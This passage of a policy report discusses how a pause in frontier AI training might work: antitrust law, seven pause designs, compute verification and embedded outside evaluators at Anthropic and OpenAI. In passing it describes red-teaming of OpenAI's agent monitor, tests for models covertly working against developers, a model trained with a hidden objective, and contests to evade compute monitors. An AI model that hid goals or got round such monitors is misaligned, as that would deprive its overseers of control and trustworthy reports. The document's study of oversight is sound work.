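Good motives are a poor defence under American antitrust law for competitors who agree to stop training. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers that had banned competitive bidding and argued that price competition would lead to unsafe buildings. The Court said that arguments against competition itself should be made to Congress. AI companies that defended an agreement to pause on safety grounds would be making much the same argument, and anyone who successfully sued them could collect three times the damage suffered.

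A company that pauses by itself under public pressure runs the least antitrust risk because it has made no agreement, while an agreement among developers runs the most. A law requiring the pause would solve the problem, since each company would be following the law and not a competitor's wishes. Appointing a single auditor would not, because the companies would still have agreed with one another to obey the auditor. Companies may lobby together for a law requiring a pause, even where they can't jointly agree to pause.

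Without a new law, the companies could ask the Justice Department beforehand whether it would challenge their plan. A favourable reply would help, but it would not stop private lawsuits. They could also rely on the Defense Production Act, which gives companies a defence against antitrust claims when they carry out an agreement the government has sponsored for national defence. The government used the Act in 2020 to let companies coordinate medical supplies during the pandemic. Using it for a pause would require an administration that wanted one.

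The US National Cooperative Research Act of 1984 is one reason companies face less antitrust risk when they share safety work. It requires courts to weigh the benefits of a joint research project against any harm to competition, and companies that have notified the authorities face ordinary damages instead of triple. Competitors could build interpretability tools together or share a set of tests. Telling each other when they will resume training or release a model is riskier, because exchanging such plans can be evidence of an illegal agreement. An independent evaluator could tell the other companies that a model had failed without revealing its developer's timetable.

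### Access for vetted defenders

Any of the seven designs could include tiered access, in which users who pass stricter checks by the provider get more powerful versions of existing models. The public might get a model that refuses to write working attacks. A hospital group, a power company or a public health agency could apply for a version that helps find and test weaknesses. A few evaluators, working inside a secure facility, would get a version without safeguards. Anthropic's restricted release of Mythos Preview was a simple form of tiered access.

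Tiered access needs only inference, so it would still be possible under even the strictest design. It would help most under that design, because outside defenders would be doing nearly all the defensive work still allowed. Under the hardwired pause, manufacturers might have to make separate chips for the defenders' version of a model if its weights differed from those of the public version.

The provider has to record how people use the stronger versions and be able to withdraw access, since someone could steal an approved organisation's account or use it for forbidden research. A software foundation could vouch for volunteer maintainers who have no employer to do so.

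### The designs side by side

| Design | Main proposer | Defensive work that survives | What needs checking | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Serve existing models only | AI Futures Project, as a stopgap | Work that customers do with existing models | Customers are genuine; no training takes place | The company's own safety research stops |
| 2. Compute limit | Several treaty proposals | Everything small | Size of runs; hidden clusters | Small capability research continues |
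| 3. Approved runs | Machine Intelligence Research Institute | Small work, and whatever reviewers accept | Plans, code, data and chip use | Delay, and vetoes by a rival |
| 4. Hardwired pause | Eichengreen, Fithian, Holliday and others | Use of approved models; training in preserves | Chip factories, old chips, preserves | Cheating needs fewer chips every year |
| 5. Limit on capability or age | Altman and Brockman; AI Futures Project | Nearly all, if an age limit exempts safety work | Test results; what each model is used for | Hard to measure capability or classify research |
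| 6. Moved resources | Institute for Progress | All, with more resources | The risk threshold; where compute and staff go | No agreed thresholds |
| 7. Pause after a failed test | Centre for the Governance of AI | Evaluation and work on the danger found | Honest tests; every company's pause | Missed dangers, antitrust law |

### One laboratory's month under two designs

A hypothetical company has 100,000 H100s, which can perform about 10^26 useful operations a month. It divides them as in Gan's example, with 45% for customers, 50% for capability research and 5% for safety. The more detailed division below is invented.

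The compute limit uses two thresholds from the draft treaty, 10^24 FLOP for a new model and 10^23 FLOP for further training of an existing one, but training below them requires no approval. The age limit bars models less than nine months old from all AI research, including safety research.

| Work | Share of compute | Under the compute limit | Under the age limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serving customers | 45% | Continues | Continues |
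| Pretraining the next model | 30% | Stops | Continues |
| Reinforcement learning to make the newest model better at programming | 10% | Stops | Continues, with older models as graders |
| 1,000 small capability experiments of 5 × 10^21 FLOP each | 5% | Continues | Continues, with people or older models in charge |
| Agents using the newest model to improve training | 5% | Continues | Stops |
| Four runs of 5 × 10^23 FLOP to make the newest model more honest | 2% | Stops | Continues |
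| Agents using the newest model for alignment research | 2% | Continues | Stops |
| Interpretability and evaluation of the newest model by people | 1% | Continues | Continues |

The compute limit and the age limit each stop two-fifths of the safety work, but they stop different parts of it. The compute limit stops the honesty runs, although the team could try them again at a fifth of the size. The age limit takes away the alignment team's best agents. If the company finishes a new model every four months, the agents would have to use one that was two or three models behind. An exemption for safety research would give the alignment team its agents back, but auditors would have to decide which of the company's agents were really working on alignment.

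The compute limit would stop capability work that uses 40% of the company's compute, compared with 5% for the age limit. These shares probably understate the age limit's effect, since METR believed that AI help accounted for much of Anthropic's recent speed-up. But the large training runs would continue under the age limit, so new frontier models would keep arriving.

The compute limit also frees 42% of the company's chips. The company could legally use them to run another 8,400 small capability experiments a month, or many more agents looking for better training methods. It would then have many improvements to try at full scale when the pause ended. A limit on run size therefore works better alongside a rule about the freed chips, such as the AI Futures Project's minimum shares of compute for customers and published safety research.

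## Building and keeping the capacity to verify

Every design for a pause needs people to verify compliance, and few such people exist. The Institute for Progress estimates that, on an optimistic count, barely 50 people in the world work on technical verification of AI. A treaty that stationed two inspectors at every data centre above 10 megawatts would need 670 to 2,650 inspectors, because there are between 335 and 1,325 such sites. The International Atomic Energy Agency covers the world's civilian nuclear sites with around 300 inspectors.

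### Checking a pause and ending one

Checking that a pause is kept takes different people and tools from judging whether it can end. All the parties could follow every rule for three years while safety research made no progress, so a clean inspection record is not a reason to restart training.

| Need | To check that a pause is kept | To judge whether it may end |
|---|---|---|
| People | Inspectors, chip engineers, investigators | Model evaluators, alignment researchers |
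| Access | Sites, chip registers, compute logs, training code | Models, training records, safety staff |
| Equipment | Meters, tamper-resistant hardware, clusters for testing both | Enough chips to run and fine-tune models |
| Procedures | What counts as a violation, and how soon inspectors may visit | What a developer must show before the next step |
| Money | Governments, for as long as the pause lasts | A source the developer does not control |

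The two jobs also encourage different mistakes. An inspectorate that would close when the pause ended has a reason to keep finding grounds for more inspection, while an evaluator who depends on a company for access has a reason to be lenient about restarting training. Separate bodies would reduce both problems, and they could still share engineers and equipment.

The equipment and procedures in the middle column have to exist before a pause starts, or inspectors will spend its first years developing them. A badly written pause could also stop that development. Engineers building a detector for hidden training need to test it on chips that are training something, which they couldn't do under a ban on all training. Exempting a small cluster from the ban would solve this cheaply.

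Evaluators are more likely to lose access and money. METR takes no payment for its risk assessments, but companies including Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI let it use their models for free. A company with no new model to release would have less reason to keep providing free access, especially if a pause lasted for years.

### Who has the capacity now

The largest government team is probably the UK's AI Security Institute, founded in 2023. In 2025 it reported having more than 100 technical staff and £66 million a year in funding. It tests models by agreement with the companies and has no legal power to demand access.

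The American equivalent is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Department of Commerce. In 2024 Congress set aside up to $10 million for its predecessor. The Institute for Progress recommends giving CAISI at least $84 million a year, and earlier recommended 184 staff. The institute considers CAISI's independence more important than its size, and wants CAISI to have a direct line to a senior White House or cabinet official and to place staff inside AI companies.

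The institute would also let CAISI sign contracts with those companies, for example to subsidise computing power for their alignment teams. Such contracts would support defensive research during a pause, but an agency that pays for a company's safety work is not well placed to judge that work.

METR and other non-profits do much of the remaining work, on terms that were quite restrictive until recently. When METR evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, it could use the finished model, read its unedited reasoning and test a "railfree" version, presumably one without the usual safeguards. But OpenAI's legal and communications teams had to approve what METR published.

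Small teams can still find serious faults. In October METR reported that one of its employees and one from Redwood Research, another non-profit, had spent three weeks attacking the system OpenAI uses to monitor its own agents. They found several new vulnerabilities. But three weeks of work by two people cannot show that no others remain, and a decision to end a pause would depend on that kind of assurance.

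All these organisations mainly evaluate models. The Institute for Progress says no organisation is responsible for making sure the tools for checking compliance with a pause are ready if governments need them.

### The promise of employee-like access

In September 2026 Amodei promised to let outside evaluators work inside Anthropic with access like an employee's, and Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. Within a week, more than 100 researchers and organisation leaders had signed AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). The signatories wanted evaluators to have full editorial control, receive no payment that depended on their findings, and do no other significant business with the company.

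Anthropic moved first, announcing in *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) that a METR team had started work. According to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, the six team members have company laptops, desks and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessors. Anthropic can require narrow redactions but cannot veto METR's findings, and METR can publicly dispute a redaction. Earlier, both Anthropic and OpenAI had sought considerable control over what outside reviewers could publish.

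OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* followed on 16 November and named four assessors. The table lists the main arrangements at both companies.

| Evaluator | Company | What it examines | Main limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR | Anthropic | Risks, incidents and company practices | No customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture |
| SecureBio | Anthropic | The chemical and biological part of a risk report | Needs Anthropic's approval to publish |
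| Accenture | Anthropic | Model behaviour and resistance to attack | Anthropic pays it, and the two have other joint business |
| Apollo Research | OpenAI | Whether models covertly work against their developers | Six people for four months; talks mainly to approved staff |
| METR | OpenAI | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Narrower than METR had proposed |
| Transluce | OpenAI | The quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks; cannot publish results on internal-only models |
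| Goodfire | OpenAI | Models' internal computations during training | Reports mainly to OpenAI's own researchers |

OpenAI's terms fall well short of Altman's promise. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that Transluce's access is not comparable to an employee's. OpenAI approves each member of the Transluce team and decides on every request for more access. However, Transluce may publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused.

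Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, points out that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), she also says that interviews with employees help evaluators find their blind spots. If an employee OpenAI has not approved contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation, which would discourage most whistleblowers.

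OpenAI had recently dismissed three safety researchers who worked closely with METR on the Hugging Face investigation. One of them, Tomek Korbak, calls Altman's pledge "an awkward overpromise" that the company wants to drop quietly. OpenAI replies that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other staff, and that it expects to deepen the arrangements. A follow-up with Transluce, planned for early 2027 with broader access, will be a fair test of whether it does.

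Anthropic's arrangement with METR is much better, but six people is a very small team for a company of its size. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs notes that large banks have whole teams of resident examiners with decades of experience. He expects METR's team to spend most of its time keeping up with internal documents. METR and Redwood had the same difficulty with Hugging Face. According to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), they had six days on site and had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than a human researcher's.

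The agreement with Accenture conflicts with the open letter. Accenture and Anthropic have run a joint business group since December 2025, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. Accenture may do good technical work, but it has a commercial reason not to upset Anthropic.

Zvi Mowshowitz points out in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that none of OpenAI's four assessments covers whether the company follows its own safety practices and commitments. This is the most important gap for a pause, because evaluators could spend months inside OpenAI without learning whether it had honored a training pause. The ban on publishing results about internal-only models would also matter more during a pause, because a company might secretly be improving those models.

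METR is in a better position at Anthropic, where its team arrived before the company announced its delay in pretraining. A large training run would be hard to hide from people with access to internal systems, and METR may publish findings about Anthropic's practices, so it could tell the public whether pretraining had stopped. Checking for capability research would be harder, because such research might produce a better architecture, and model architecture is off limits to METR.

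An evaluator also has to ask for documents, whereas a court can order a company to produce them. California sued OpenAI in November, alleging that the Hugging Face attack was one of 80 incidents that showed a loss of control, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. The lawsuit will be slow and cover only past events, but it could uncover things that OpenAI would never show an evaluator.

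### A consortium to build the tools

The Institute for Progress proposes an AI Verification Consortium, led jointly by CAISI and the industry, to fill the gap in compliance checking. The consortium would decide what governments and companies might want to verify, set deadlines for the tools, and pay technical teams to build them.

Equipment is the first obstacle. A single modern AI server costs hundreds of thousands of dollars, a full rack more than $3 million, and a good cluster for prototypes perhaps tens of millions. Most university groups can't afford that, and no cloud provider will let customers take apart its chips to see whether a seal holds. The consortium would ask AI companies and cloud providers to donate hardware that researchers could tamper with and break.

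It would also offer prizes for well-defined problems, such as telling what a chip is doing from its power use. The more interesting idea is an adversarial contest in which each team gets a cluster of under a megawatt, designs its own monitoring, and signs mock agreements with the other teams about how it will use its chips. Teams win money for cheating without getting caught, or for proving that another team cheated.

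That contest would provide evidence, which nobody has today, of how well electricity monitors work against outsiders trying to evade them. Tests so far have used one chip or a simulation, and the monitors caught disguises that their own designers had thought of. A rival government would put far more effort into evasion, and well-paid teams with real hardware are the closest available substitute for one.

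The winning methods would go into a pilot data centre that can run frontier models while providing proof of its activities. Intelligence agencies would attack the pilot to find its weaknesses. They would also improve their own ways of finding undeclared foreign chips.

The institute cites Project Vela as a precedent for government research on verification. The US Defense Department started Vela in 1959 to develop ways to detect nuclear explosions, four years before the first treaty that limited testing. The first Vela satellites were launched within days of the treaty taking effect, so the United States had to rely on Soviet promises only briefly.

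### What would put verification out of reach

Waiting is risky because some developments would make a later pause much harder to verify. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) lists 15 developments that could take away governments' ability to restrain AI and rates how reversible each one is.

| Rating | Developments |
|---|---|
| Almost impossible to reverse | More efficient algorithms; new kinds of AI or much heavier use of inference; the creation of a catastrophically dangerous model; its release; the release of models that can survive without people |
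| Difficult | Existing chips that nobody can track; new chips that nobody can track; training spread over small clusters; failed limits on research; society's dependence on AI; a more divided world |
| Reversible | Ways of fooling chip monitors; political influence of AI companies; states' refusal of inspection; weak enforcement |

Training a dangerous model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, but a few chips can run it. Inspectors can therefore concentrate on large clusters until such a model exists, after which they also have to worry about every small cluster that might hold a copy.

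Even if the developer deleted the model, nobody could prove that every copy was gone. During training, the developer spreads copies of the weights over many chips and saves the model at regular intervals. The weights of the largest open models total about a terabyte, which fits on a cheap portable drive. Someone could also extract weights by measuring a chip's electrical activity, and the developer would be best placed to do so. The difficulty of verifying deletion is a strong argument against exempting new frontier models from a pause, even for safety research.

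Barnett counts a model as catastrophically dangerous if it could cause a catastrophe, substantially help to build a model that could, or be modified to do either. He thinks existing systems don't meet that definition, so his plan would not restrict inference on them. If current models already meet it, as METR's findings at Anthropic suggest they might, inspectors need to monitor inference from the first day of a pause.

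The ratings are Barnett's judgements, and at least one seems optimistic. He treats states' refusal of inspection as reversible, and points out that the United States and the Soviet Union accepted intrusive nuclear inspections despite deep distrust. But members of the Biological Weapons Convention have gone half a century without agreeing on inspections.

He recommends steps that would cost little today. Governments would trace existing chips, restrict small buyers' direct purchases in favour of cloud access, and keep chip manufacturing concentrated in a few places. New chips would have to confirm their location to work. Developers would report dangerous capabilities, and the United States and China could begin by telling each other where their largest data centres are.

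### Whether verification has to come first

Barnett thinks governments should act early because nobody will recognise the point of no return when it arrives. His figures support this view. He cites estimates that better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given capability by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. A training run that takes 10,000 chips now would take about 1,100 in two years at the slowest rate and three at the fastest. The fastest rate is hard to believe, but even the slowest would soon make the run too small for satellites to detect reliably.

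Verification capacity also takes a long time to build. If chips that keep a trustworthy record of their own work take two to five years to develop, a government that started during a crisis might wait through most of a three-year pause before it had them.

Governments need not wait until verification is ready before they pause. OpenAI stopped work within days of an incident, without outside inspectors. Two rival governments could switch off their largest clusters and let each other's inspectors confirm that the power was off. If the danger were urgent, waiting years for better meters would be unreasonable, and a company that opposed any pause could always argue that the meters weren't ready.

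Without better verification tools, though, a verified pause has to be crude. The Institute for Progress expects a reliable international agreement today to require mass inspections or the shutdown of data centres, and warns that "pacing" could become a euphemism for pausing. Investing early in verification therefore also protects defensive research, which would lose access to its chips in a shutdown.

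Some verification tools would be useful even without a pause. For example, companies could use them to prove to one another that they had kept the most dangerous virology data out of their training sets, a precaution that may be too costly for one company to take alone.

### Racing, secrets and misuse

Outside scrutiny might make people comfortable with a race that ought to stop. According to CNA, AI companies present evaluators as a way to develop the technology safely without slowing down. Mowshowitz makes a related criticism of Anthropic in his review of Amodei's second essay. Anthropic hopes to improve the industry by showing that responsible practices are possible, but he argues that it also encourages others to race by racing to superintelligence itself.

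The danger comes mostly from evaluations that have no consequences. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that embedded evaluations may achieve little if their findings have little influence on decisions. A company could address this by stating in advance which findings would make it stop training. The objection applies less to work on meters and test clusters, because a device that detects training doesn't certify any model as safe.

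The risk of leaking secrets is a better reason for caution with foreign inspectors than with domestic evaluators. Anthropic already trusts its own staff with valuable information, so six more people under contract add little to that risk. An inspector from a rival country might be a spy, and a contract would not help much after a leak. The Institute for Progress proposes meters that send no sensitive data out of a building, as well as an AI inspector that examines private records, reports only whether the agreement has been broken, and then has its memory wiped. Getting both sides to trust that AI system may be the hardest part.

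The most serious of these worries is that the powers will be misused. If a chip works only after it has confirmed its location, whoever controls that check might be able to switch off a foreign hospital's computers, or a domestic critic's. Test clusters, prizes and trained inspectors give no one that kind of control. The Institute for Progress includes a low risk of misuse among its criteria for early measures. A cautious government could begin with test clusters, prizes and inspectors, and delay compulsory controls on chips until the controls had a court to oversee them and an expiry date.

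### Evaluators without new models

A long pause might leave evaluators out of practice. Existing models would keep them busy at first, but after five years many of them would never have examined a new frontier model, and the most ambitious might have left for fields where more was happening. The first model trained after the pause might behave in ways none of the remaining evaluators had seen.

Evaluators could practise on models that someone has altered without telling them how. In 2025, Anthropic researchers trained a model to pursue a hidden objective and challenged four teams to find it. Three teams succeeded, but the fourth, which could only prompt the model and read its answers, did not. Exercises like this need only small training runs and could become harder every year. They would also show how much access evaluators need.

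Inspectors need practice as well, because they might go years without seeing a violation if countries comply with the pause. Governments could hide a training run in a monitored data centre to test whether inspectors find it, as the nuclear test-ban treaty organisation did when it staged a full mock inspection in Jordan in 2014.

No exercise can fully imitate a model more capable than any that exists, because its designers can include only the failures they can imagine. Restarting training in small steps would help, because evaluators could learn which of their skills still work before having to judge a much stronger model.
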